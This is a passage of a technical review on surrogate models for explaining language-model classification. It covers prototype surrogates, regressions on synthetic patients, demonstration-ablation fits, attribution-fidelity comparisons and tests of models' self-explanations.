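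Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Gao and Gao mostly report average margins, which don't show how many individual labels a simple model of the lookup would predict correctly. To measure this, someone would have to build a surrogate with the two-valued kernel, the switch, a recency term and a word-meaning term, and compare its labels with the target model's on new queries. The recency and word-meaning terms would have to be fitted to the target model's answers, because the demonstrations don't determine them.

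## Can a surrogate fitted to the model's own outputs do better?

A surrogate fitted to the target model's own labels can reproduce labels that a surrogate fitted to the demonstrations misses, because the model's labels also reflect what it learned in training. One such surrogate gave the same label as the target model on about 90% of texts, averaged over four models and four datasets. However, most experiments with these surrogates examine how a language model labels a text in general, not how it uses the demonstrations in a prompt.

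### A different training target

Instead of the given labels, an output-fitted surrogate g learns from the label t(x) that the target model returned for each of many texts, so it makes

Σ loss(g(xⱼ), t(xⱼ))

as small as possible. Suppose the target model labels a thousand film reviews, each time with the same four demonstrations in the prompt. A logistic regression on those labels can learn that "wasted" counts towards "negative", even though none of the four demonstrations contains the word.

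Fitting the surrogate to the model's own outputs requires extra runs of the target model, and the surrogate no longer separates the effect of the model's training from that of the prompt. A negative weight on "wasted" could come from either or both. Fitting a second surrogate to the model's zero-shot labels for the same reviews would partly separate the two, since any clear difference between the two sets of weights would be due to the prompt.

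### Prototype sentences

*Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) describes a surrogate called ProtoSurE that compares the sentences of a text with 10 to 100 learned prototypes. It embeds every sentence in the training texts, clusters the embeddings and uses the cluster centres as the initial prototypes. Training then adjusts the prototypes, and a weight for each prototype-class pair, to reproduce the target model's labels. Readers see each prototype as the training sentence closest to it.

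The surrogate multiplies each sentence's similarity to a prototype by that prototype's weight for a class, then adds the result to the class's score. In one example, a hotel guest's remark about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. The prototype's weight for "positive" is 0.95, so the remark adds 0.87 to the "positive" score. Remarks about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45.

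These are the shares of texts on which ProtoSurE and the target model gave the same label. DBPedia contains Wikipedia descriptions in four classes, and the complaints also have four classes.

| Target model | Hotel reviews | DBPedia | Consumer complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.4% | 91.0% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.7% | 70.2% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.6% | 94.7% | 87.0% |
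| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 98.7% | 87.0% | 84.4% |

The average is 89.58% when a fourth dataset, of film reviews, is included. Some of the figures are less exact than they look, since a second table gives 80.1% instead of 87.4% for Llama-3.2-3B on the complaints, using what seems to be the same method.

These results measure raw agreement, and any competent classifier would agree with an accurate language model on easy reviews. Training the same surrogate on the true labels, as Craven and Shavlik did with their ordinary tree, would show how much of the agreement comes from learning the task.

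ProtoSurE also uses scores for how much each word of a text influenced the target model's output. Computing them requires the target model's gradients, and scoring a new text requires running the target model on the same text whose label the surrogate is supposed to predict. Removing the scores lowered average agreement by only 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, so a version for closed models, which would have to omit them, should work nearly as well.

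ProtoSurE also needs fairly few queries. Trained on 128 texts, it matched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 95.0% of the hotel reviews, compared with 98.4% when trained on 1,024. On most datasets, the gains levelled off after about 512 texts.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoSurE ignores the order of sentences and assumes that each one makes sense by itself. It also can't easily explain a text as short as "A terrific cast, wasted on a dull script". The whole review gets a single embedding, so the explanation would point to similar sentences and not to the word "wasted".

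ProtoSurE takes only the text to be labelled as input, and Wei and colleagues' problem setup doesn't include demonstrations, so their agreement figures don't transfer directly to in-context classification. A researcher could train ProtoSurE on labels the target model returned with one fixed set of demonstrations in the prompt. But if the demonstrations changed with each query, as in Narnoli and Surdeanu's experiments, the surrogate's input wouldn't reflect the change.

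### Twenty thousand imaginary patients

A researcher who writes the inputs can choose which features vary. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, generated 20,000 imaginary patients with random values for 20 risk factors, such as age, blood pressure and smoking. They described each patient in a sentence and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They collected ten answers per patient from each model and fitted a linear regression to the model's 200,000 answers.

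In GPT-4's regression, diabetes adds 14.6 percentage points to the risk and current smoking adds 5.4. In Gemini's, they add 4.9 and 2.6. The researchers drew most of the risk factors independently, so the regression can separate their effects. This is harder with real patients, whose blood pressure tends to rise with age. But drawing the factors independently also gives some of the imaginary patients combinations of values that doctors would rarely see.

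The regressions explained 68% to 88% of the variation in the model's answers. Similar experiments on stroke risk, kidney function and lung capacity gave values between 72% and 98%. Overfitting is hardly a concern with so many answers and so few weights, but the percentages apply only to patients sampled in the same way.

Even there, a linear fit can be badly wrong at the extremes. For a healthy 40-year-old woman who has never smoked, the published formula for GPT-4 gives a ten-year risk of about −13% (calculated with typical healthy readings, such as a blood pressure of 115 over 75). GPT-4 itself is unlikely to return a negative risk. Fitting the log-odds of the risk instead would rule out negative values.

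The surrogates also ranked real patients by risk slightly better than a standard clinical formula did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the GPT-4 surrogate scored 0.736 and the formula 0.727. Han, Kim and colleagues treat predictive performance as a condition for trusting the surrogate's account of the language model. But predictive performance measures how accurate the surrogate is about patients, not how closely it matches the language model, and a faithful surrogate of a poor model would predict poorly too. The researchers also count it as an advantage that the surrogate's estimates vary smoothly while the language models' answers bunch around certain values, but this is a difference between the surrogate and the models it is meant to match.

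The kidney experiment shows that this design can detect a race adjustment in a model's outputs. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from age, sex and a blood test, and until recently a common equation also raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients. Medical societies have since rejected that adjustment. The regressions imply that GPT-4 raised its estimate by 15.3% when the patient was Black, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 0.8%. A surrogate fitted to demonstrations could detect such an adjustment only if the demonstrations contained it.

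All these prompts were zero-shot, and the answers were numbers rather than classes, so the results don't show how well a linear model would match in-context classification. The method would be easier to apply to that setting than the results. A researcher could give the model the same imaginary patients twice, with and without a fixed set of demonstrations, then fit a linear model to each set of answers and compare the coefficients. If the demonstrations paired smoking with low risk, the change in the coefficient for smoking would measure how far the model had followed them.

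### The model's stated reasons

*LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) uses the reasons that the language model gives for its answer instead of words or risk factors. The method asks the model for the probability that a review is positive, together with its reasons and a weight for each one. It repeats this ten times, then asks the model to condense the resulting list to five reasons and weight them. It then changes the weights slightly at random, returns them to the model with the same review, and records the new probability. A linear regression from the weights to the probabilities is the surrogate for that one review.

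The size of the random changes matters. If they are large, the relationship may curve, and if they are small, random variation in the answers hides it. With d reasons, n altered sets of weights, noise variance σ² and curvature H, the expected squared error for changes of up to δ is about

‖H‖²δ⁴/36 + σ²/(nδᵈ),

which is smallest at δ = (9dσ²/(n‖H‖²))^(1/(4+d)). Chen and colleagues estimate H and σ² from the answers and discard any that lie outside this range. The second term comes from a simpler estimator, a local average, so the result is only a guide. Discarding answers this way raised the share of variation explained by 1 to 16 percentage points.

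The linear fit is still weak. Across four language models and three tasks, it explained an average of 16% to 42% of the variation in the stated probabilities. Chen and colleagues argue that this is mostly because a nearly certain language model barely changes its answer, leaving little variation to explain. That may be right, but the surrogate's coefficients would then be small and hard to estimate.

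In a second test, a language model rewrote each text to reflect altered weights, and the surrogate predicted the target model's probability for the new version. The average squared error was between 0.004 and 0.076, so the predictions were typically off by about 0.06 to 0.28. The surrogate beat the three naive baselines in every case, but none of them reused the target model's probability for the original text. Such a baseline would be hard to beat, since the rewritten texts stayed close in meaning to the originals. The table also lists a squared error of 0.365 for always predicting 0.5, which must be a mistake because that error can't exceed 0.25.

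The surrogate needs the weights that the target model outputs for the rewritten text to make these predictions, so it can't label a text before the target model has processed it. The prompts that Chen and colleagues print contain instructions and the text but no demonstrations, so the fit describes zero-shot answers. A model given demonstrations might give different reasons or respond differently to the same ones.

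### Removing demonstrations at random

ProtoSurE and the medical regressions describe how the answer changes with the query. To measure what the demonstrations contribute, a researcher can keep the query fixed and vary the demonstrations. Each run leaves out a random subset of them and records the log-odds of the label. The surrogate is then

log-odds ≈ b₀ + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is 1 if demonstration i is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. The weight wᵢ is the estimated effect of including that demonstration. The intercept b₀ is the predicted log-odds when the prompt has none, so it stands for the zero-shot label.

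Take "A terrific cast, wasted on a dull script" as the query and three demonstrations:

- A: "Terrific cast, sharp script" (positive)
- B: "Dull from start to finish" (negative)
- C: "I want my two hours back" (negative)

Three demonstrations have only eight subsets, so the researcher can try them all. Suppose the target model gives these log-odds of "positive" (the numbers are invented):

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Target model | Linear surrogate |
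|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B | −1.80 | −1.85 |
| C | −1.40 | −1.45 |
| A and B | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B and C | −2.20 | −2.15 |
| A, B and C | −0.40 | −0.45 |

The best fit has an intercept of −1.15 and weights of +1.7 for A, −0.7 for B and −0.3 for C. With all three demonstrations, the predicted log-odds are −0.45, a probability of 0.39 for "positive", so the label is "negative". The demonstrations together raise the log-odds by 0.7, towards "positive", so the "negative" label comes from the intercept. An unweighted vote would also return "negative", but because of B and C.

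In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use this method to trace a response to sentences in a document. They found that a response usually depends on only a few sentences, so they fit the log-odds of the original response with a lasso penalty, which sets most weights to zero. In one example, 32 runs of Llama-3-8B were enough for a context of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same fit to individual tokens.

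The lasso may suit demonstrations less well. Gao and Gao found that small models look up all the demonstrations of the query's class in much the same way, so the influence may be spread over many of them, and a lasso could keep one and drop the rest. Ten demonstrations require only eleven estimates, so a few dozen runs should be enough without the lasso. But those runs explain only one query, and explaining the 872 sentences of SST-2 at 32 runs each would take almost 28,000 runs.

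Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate their surrogate partly by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random parts of the context. This correlation doesn't depend on the intercept, so two surrogates that differ only in their intercepts would get the same score but could give opposite labels. A test of label fidelity therefore has to include the intercept.

In *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, Chang and Jia (2022) fitted linear models to in-context classification. For each experiment, they drew about 50,000 prompts of three or four demonstrations from a pool of 1,000 labelled examples, and they ran them mainly on GPT-J and OPT-13B. For each query, they predicted the margin by which the correct label beat the others, using a separate weight for every example at every position. Their surrogate can therefore reflect the order of the demonstrations,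 which a vote ignores. They report that it accurately approximated the margins on new prompts across several tasks, which is the most direct evidence here that the effects of demonstrations roughly add up. The longest experiment took more than 500 GPU hours.

The intercept in this version doesn't represent the zero-shot label, because every prompt fills every position. Adding 1 to all the weights for the first position and subtracting 1 from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. To estimate the zero-shot label, the researcher needs prompts of different lengths, including some with no demonstrations.

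Chang and Jia also used the weights to select helpful examples. With four of the selected negative reviews in the prompt and no positive ones, GPT-J labelled 72.8% of SST-2 test sentences correctly, compared with 51.7% for negative reviews chosen at random. A vote among the examples' labels could not capture this difference, because it would return "negative" every time and score 50%. The selected reviews apparently helped the model apply what it had learned in training.

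A linear model can't represent effects that depend on combinations of demonstrations, such as the switch that Gao and Gao found for repeated labels or the collapse that Liu found in prompts with only one label. Randomly removing demonstrations often leaves only one label. Of the 16 subsets of the four film reviews, six contain only one label and one is empty, so the fitted weights partly reflect the model's behavior on prompts quite unlike the full one. Refitting on the nine subsets with both labels would show how much these prompts affect the weights, although the intercept would then be extrapolated.

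### Adding the zero-shot answer to a vote

Random removal needs a new fit for every query. A simpler design uses the same three numbers for all of them:

log-odds = a · z + b · v + c.

The zero-shot log-odds z of "positive" represent what the model learned in training. The kernel vote v is the share of the weight on positive demonstrations minus the share on negative ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. The constant c allows for a general preference for one label. A researcher would run the target model on each query with and without demonstrations, then estimate a, b and c by linear regression. This surrogate still needs to be tested, since the experiments described so far don't establish how faithful it would be.

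Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a reason for adding the terms. Treat the zero-shot answer as the prior, and suppose that each demonstration has the same label as the query with probability q, independently of the others and of the evidence behind z. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative demonstrations, the revised log-odds are

z + (n₊ − n₋) · ln(q / (1 − q)).

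If q is 0.7, each positive demonstration adds about 0.85. A query with z = −2 becomes "positive" only if positive demonstrations outnumber negative ones by at least three. For an unweighted vote over n demonstrations, this is the combined surrogate with a = 1, b = n · ln(q / (1 − q)) and c = 0.

The independence assumption is doubtful. Similar reviews share words with one another and with the query, so the formula can count the same evidence several times. Estimating a and b from the target model's answers accounts for some of this overlap and doesn't require the model to follow Bayes' rule.

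Ordinary prompts may not be enough to estimate a and b separately, because z and v both tend to follow the true label. Suppose that v happens to equal 0.3 · z for every query. Then a surrogate with a = 0.8 and b = 3 gives exactly the same predictions as one with a = 1.7 and b = 0, which ignores the demonstrations. Flipping the labels in the prompt reverses v and leaves z alone, so it separates the two:

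| Query with z = 2 and v = 0.6 | a = 0.8, b = 3 | a = 1.7, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 3.4 (positive) | 3.4 (positive) |
| Flipped labels | −0.2 (negative) | 3.4 (positive) |

The researcher should therefore fit the surrogate to a mix of true and flipped prompts, and test it on queries that appear in neither. If flipping also changes how much the model relies on its training, a and b will differ between the two kinds of prompt, and a single formula won't fit both.

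The combined surrogate is useful only if it matches more labels than either of its parts. This will be hard to show on SST-2, where Krishna Kumar's demonstrations changed only about a tenth of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's zero-shot labels, so the vote can add little. The vote could add more on the duplicate questions in QQP, where most of the labels changed. But if the demonstrations mainly corrected a preference for one label, the constant c might account for much of that change without the vote.

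When a closed model returns no probabilities, z can be its zero-shot label, coded as 1 or −1, and a logistic regression can predict the label the model gives with demonstrations. This coding doesn't distinguish confident answers from doubtful ones. In either version, a reader can inspect the vote but not how the target model produces its zero-shot answer. Replacing z with the output of a surrogate such as ProtoSurE, trained on the zero-shot labels, would let the reader inspect that part too, but would add a second source of error.

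This surrogate would probably fail when the labels are arbitrary. The zero-shot answer gives no useful preference between "foo" and "bar", so the surrogate's prediction depends on the vote. A capable model could instead learn from the prompt which word marks bad reviews, then judge the query using what it learned in training. The surrogate adds these two sources, so no choice of a, b and c can reproduce an answer that uses them in sequence.

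## Does a surrogate that matches the labels explain them?

A surrogate can predict most of a language model's labels and still explain them incorrectly. To test its explanation, a researcher has to change the prompt and check whether the surrogate and the language model respond in the same way.

### The case for prediction, and Rudin's objection

People who understand a classifier can predict its label for a new text and notice when a label is unexpected. A surrogate that predicts the classifier's labels lets them do both. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that any explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. By that standard, a kNN vote that matches GPT-4o-mini's labels on nine in ten news stories explains something about the model, even if nothing inside the model resembles a vote.

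Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that if a surrogate agrees with a model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user who can't tell which ones has no reason to trust any of them. This is less of a problem when the user has both the surrogate's label and the model's, because she can discard the explanation whenever they differ.

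However, some of the matches are luck. On SST-2, the vote did about as well as if it had copied 44% of GPT-4o-mini's labels and guessed the rest. By that arithmetic, nearly two in five of its matching labels would be coincidences, and nothing distinguishes them from the other matches.

Rudin also argues that a surrogate can match a model almost perfectly while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS computed from age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through those correlations. She would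 call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

### Neighbours or words

The same ambiguity arises with the surrogates for news stories. On 50 AG News prompts, Narnoli and Surdeanu found that GPT-4o-mini's kappa was 0.87 with the kNN vote and 0.84 with the logistic regression. If the four topics were equally common, these values imply that the vote differed from the model on about five stories and the regression on about six, so both matched it on at least 39 of the same stories.

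Each of those stories has two competing explanations. For the headline "Airlines Agree to Cuts at O'Hare", the vote would attribute the label to the labels of the ten retrieved stories, while the regression would attribute it to words such as "airlines" or "flights". A difference of one story in 50 doesn't justify choosing one explanation over the other.

Changing the prompt is a better way to choose between the two explanations than checking whether they match the labels. If the researcher rewrites the headline but keeps the ten demonstrations, the vote's prediction can't change, because it only counts the demonstrations' labels. The regression's prediction may change, since the new words can have different weights. Both explanations fail if GPT-4o-mini is answering from parametric memory.

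### Agreeing on the answer and on the evidence

Chlenski and colleagues measured how far surrogates that agree with a target model on answers also agree with it on evidence. Their surrogates are language models, so the results apply only by analogy to surrogates that are votes or regressions. These simpler surrogates may well do worse, since they share neither the target model's design nor its training text. The prompts also had no demonstrations, only a short passage and a true-or-false question about it.

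The experiment covered eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and 3,270 questions from BoolQ. For each question, the researchers deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded

effect of a sentence = log-odds with the full prompt − log-odds without the sentence.

Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation, r², between the effects of all 27,516 deletions on two models. Across the 55 pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the deletion effects. When the researchers ran the surrogate themselves and reached the target through an interface, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for the effects was only 0.168.

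Random variation in the answers doesn't explain the limited agreement, since Chlenski and colleagues estimated from repeated runs that even the noisiest pair could have reached 0.913. Some of the agreement is uninformative, because deleting the question weakens any model's answer. When they shuffled the effects among comparable sentences, an r² of 0.175 remained. When they considered only sentences from the passage, the median r² was 0.404 and shuffling left 0.017, so the models do share some of their evidence.

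Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models often give the same answer for different reasons. The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 overstates this difference, because pooling the questions inflates the first figure, as it did for Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o. For example, two models' log-odds might average +4 on questions whose answer is "true" and −4 on an equal number whose answer is "false", and otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. Their pooled r² would be 0.64, although it would be 0 within either group.

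Holding the true answer fixed removes this effect:

| Questions | Median r², log-odds | Median r², deletion effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| True answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| True answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The deletion effects hardly change within one answer class, because subtracting one log-odds from another cancels any constant difference between the classes. The order reverses in the last two rows, perhaps partly because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of the log-odds, which lowers their correlation. The table suggests that these models agree moderately on evidence, and that high pooled agreement on answers doesn't measure their agreement on evidence.

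Agreement on answers is still a good way to choose a surrogate. Pairs that ranked high on one measure tended to rank high on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Similar attention patterns are a much worse guide. Among the five models run locally, the median r² for average attention was 0.904, but attention in one model explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's deletion effects.

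Agreement also varies widely between questions, which the averages don't show. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o and ranked the questions by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's answer. The two models had the same most influential sentence for 82% of the questions in the top third and 47% of the rest. In the top third, choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would have found GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time, and guessing would have found it 29% of the time.

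Qwen explained other models' mistakes poorly, and those are often what a user most wants to understand. When a target model was wrong and Qwen was right, the same sentence was most influential for both only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

Few deletions change the label, so these comparisons depend on log-odds. If removing a sentence lowers the log-odds from 5 to 3, the probability of the label falls from 99.3% to 95.3% and the label stays the same. Some interfaces, including those for the Claude and GPT-5 families, don't return log-probabilities, so a researcher using them would have to run the original and shortened prompts hundreds of times each and count how often the other label appears.

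Partial access also causes problems. The interfaces in the study returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so a label with a very low probability could be missing. On ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, 13.5% to 51% of the label scores were missing, depending on the model. Replacing missing scores with an extreme value can badly distort the result. On BoolQ, it would have lowered the median for deletion effects from 0.404 to 0.165 when one model was local and the other hosted. Omitting the missing scores, as the researchers did there, avoids this distortion but excludes the cases in which the target model is most certain.

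### Five changes to one prompt

For in-context classification, the natural things to change are the demonstrations. Suppose that a prompt has five film reviews, and that their similarities to the query are as follows:

- A: positive, 0.90
- B: negative, 0.70
- C: positive, 0.50
- D: positive, 0.40
- E: negative, 0.30

The target model returns "positive", as do an unweighted vote over all five demonstrations and a kernel regression with τ = 0.1. The next table shows the share each surrogate gives to "positive" after a change to the prompt. The last column shows the label from a model that ignores the demonstrations and answers from parametric memory.

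| Change | Unweighted vote | Kernel regression | Memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, positive | 0.88, positive | positive |
| Relabel A as negative | 0.40, negative | 0.02, negative | positive |
| Relabel D as negative | 0.40, negative | 0.88, positive | positive |
| Delete A | 0.50, tie | 0.15, negative | positive |
| Replace A with a positive review of similarity 0.40 | 0.60, positive | 0.19, negative | positive |
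| Reorder the reviews | 0.60, positive | 0.88, positive | positive |

All three explanations fit the original label, but each fits a different pattern of changes. If the target model switches to "negative" when A gets a new label but not when D does, the vote is wrong and the kernel may be right. If the model keeps "positive" when another favourable review replaces A, the kernel is wrong. The small models that Gao and Gao analysed would probably keep "positive" in that case. Any change in the target model's answer after the examples are reordered counts against both surrogates.

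Each kind of change has side effects, so one kind is not enough. Deleting a review shortens the prompt and moves the reviews after it. Relabelling a review leaves the text in place but introduces a label that contradicts what the model learned in training. Replacing a review avoids both problems, but the new review may differ from the original in more than its similarity to the query.

With a single demonstration, both surrogates always return its label, so changing the label always changes their answer. Target models vary in how they respond to the label. On language-inference tasks, *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) compared single demonstrations with different labels and found that the label affected the performance of most models but had no significant effect on Mistral's. Performance is an average, so Mistral's individual answers may still have changed with the label.

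The score for such a test should cover many queries. Where log-odds are available, the researcher can correlate the surrogate's changes with the target model's, as Chlenski and colleagues do. Removing any positive review will tend to make "positive" less likely in both classifiers, which can produce a correlation by itself. The researcher should therefore adapt their shuffling control by shuffling the surrogate's effects among demonstrations with the same label and seeing how much the correlation drops. For the unweighted vote it can't drop at all, because within a prompt the vote treats all demonstrations with the same label alike and so can't show which of them mattered.

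When only labels are available, overall agreement is misleading. If 5% of changes to the input alter the target model's label, a surrogate that never predicts a label change is right 95% of the time. Two more useful measures are the share of the model's label changes that the surrogate predicted and the share of the surrogate's predicted changes that occurred.

### When one demonstration is wrong

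Changing a single demonstration can affect a language model much more than it affects a vote. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested this on four Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They chose two tasks that the models could do with demonstrations but could only guess at without them. In one, the model works out a hidden arithmetic operation from solved examples. In the other, it learns what invented words mean, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat".

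The researchers then made one demonstration follow a different rule, for instance multiplication where the others used addition. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. It still fell with eight demonstrations, even though seven followed the correct rule.

When the change turned a right answer on the arithmetic task into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the odd demonstration's rule 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B, so most of these errors were not random. How much the change hurt accuracy also depended on where the odd demonstration appeared in the prompt.

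When seven demonstrations followed one rule and one followed another, a majority vote among the rules would have made no mistakes, wherever the odd demonstration appeared. A steep kernel would have followed the odd demonstration only when it was the closest to the query. Neither surrogate explains well what these models did, even though both would have matched nearly all of the models' correct answers on the clean prompts.

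It is less clear how much one wrong label matters in ordinary text classification. Jiao and colleagues deliberately excluded tasks that a model can do from parametric memory, whereas Min and colleagues found that even random labels on every demonstration reduced performance only slightly on familiar tasks. Jiao and colleagues' results are probably most relevant to prompts with arbitrary labels or categories the user has invented.

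### Asking the model for its own rule

A language model can also describe how it chose a label. A stated rule works much like a surrogate, because a reader can apply it to new texts and compare the results with the model's labels. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) tests whether the rule GPT-4 reports would produce GPT-4's own classifications. *LAMP* combines self-explanation with a surrogate by fitting a linear model to the reasons that the language model gives.

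Early models were bad at stating rules they could follow. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, gave models 64 labelled strings of words and a simple rule to discover, such as whether a string contains "lizard". They included altered strings to rule out similar rules, and tested each model on the three rules it followed best. GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, GPT-3 7% and the smaller Curie 1%. GPT-3 had labelled about 90% of new kinds of altered strings correctly, so it mostly failed at describing the rule. After further training, GPT-3 followed ten rules even more reliably but stated none of them correctly in 200 attempts.

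Sherburn and colleagues consider a correct statement necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A model might be checking for "lizard" or the made-up word "zyrpluk", and tests without "zyrpluk" would never reveal the second condition. Surrogates have the same limit, since their agreement with a model is known only for the kinds of input someone has tested.

More recent models give more useful explanations. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 of them, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on short descriptions of patients, employees and other cases. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

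gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of errors that the explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of one third. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's account of itself contains some information that an outside observer lacks.

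The explanations also misled predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five were wrong after reading one. In one dilemma, a car would kill either four men or four women. GPT-5.2 let the car continue into the men and explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) sets up a similar test with human participants and also allows for explanations that make predictions worse.

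Mayne and colleagues used prompts without demonstrations and didn't test a vote or a regression. But a researcher could use their score to compare these surrogates with the model's own explanation. The predictors would see the neighbours behind a vote, the word weights of a regression, or the model's explanation, and the researcher would measure which removes the most errors.

### Which uses need causes

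A surrogate can help screen labels for human review even if its reasons for a label differ from the model's. On SST-2, a reviewer who read only the sentences that the vote and GPT-4o-mini label differently would read 28% of the sentences and find about half of the model's mistakes. The model mislabels about 15% of those sentences, compared with 5% of the rest (calculated from Narnoli and Surdeanu's figures). A perfectly faithful surrogate couldn't be used this way, because its labels would never differ from the model's.

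A surrogate can also help monitor a hosted model. If the two have agreed on 91% of news stories for months and agreement drops to 80%, either the model or the stories have probably changed. The user can investigate the drop without knowing why the two agreed before.

Repairing a prompt requires knowing what caused the error. If two misleading demonstrations produce a wrong label in the surrogate's vote, removing them helps only if the target model also relied on them. Similarly, a writer who is told which words led a model to mark her post as offensive may change them and get the same label if the model didn't rely on those words. An accusation that a model relies on race or sex needs causal evidence most of all, as the dispute over COMPAS illustrates.

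For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would avoid the problem by using the simple model itself. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that anyone who wants to use a black box for such a decision should first prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Rudin reports that three short rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does.

Under the proposal, the vote would replace GPT-4o-mini on AG News, where the two are about equally accurate. The ten neighbours would then be the real reason for each label, although the network that measures similarity would remain opaque. On SST-2, the same change would lower accuracy by 20 percentage points.
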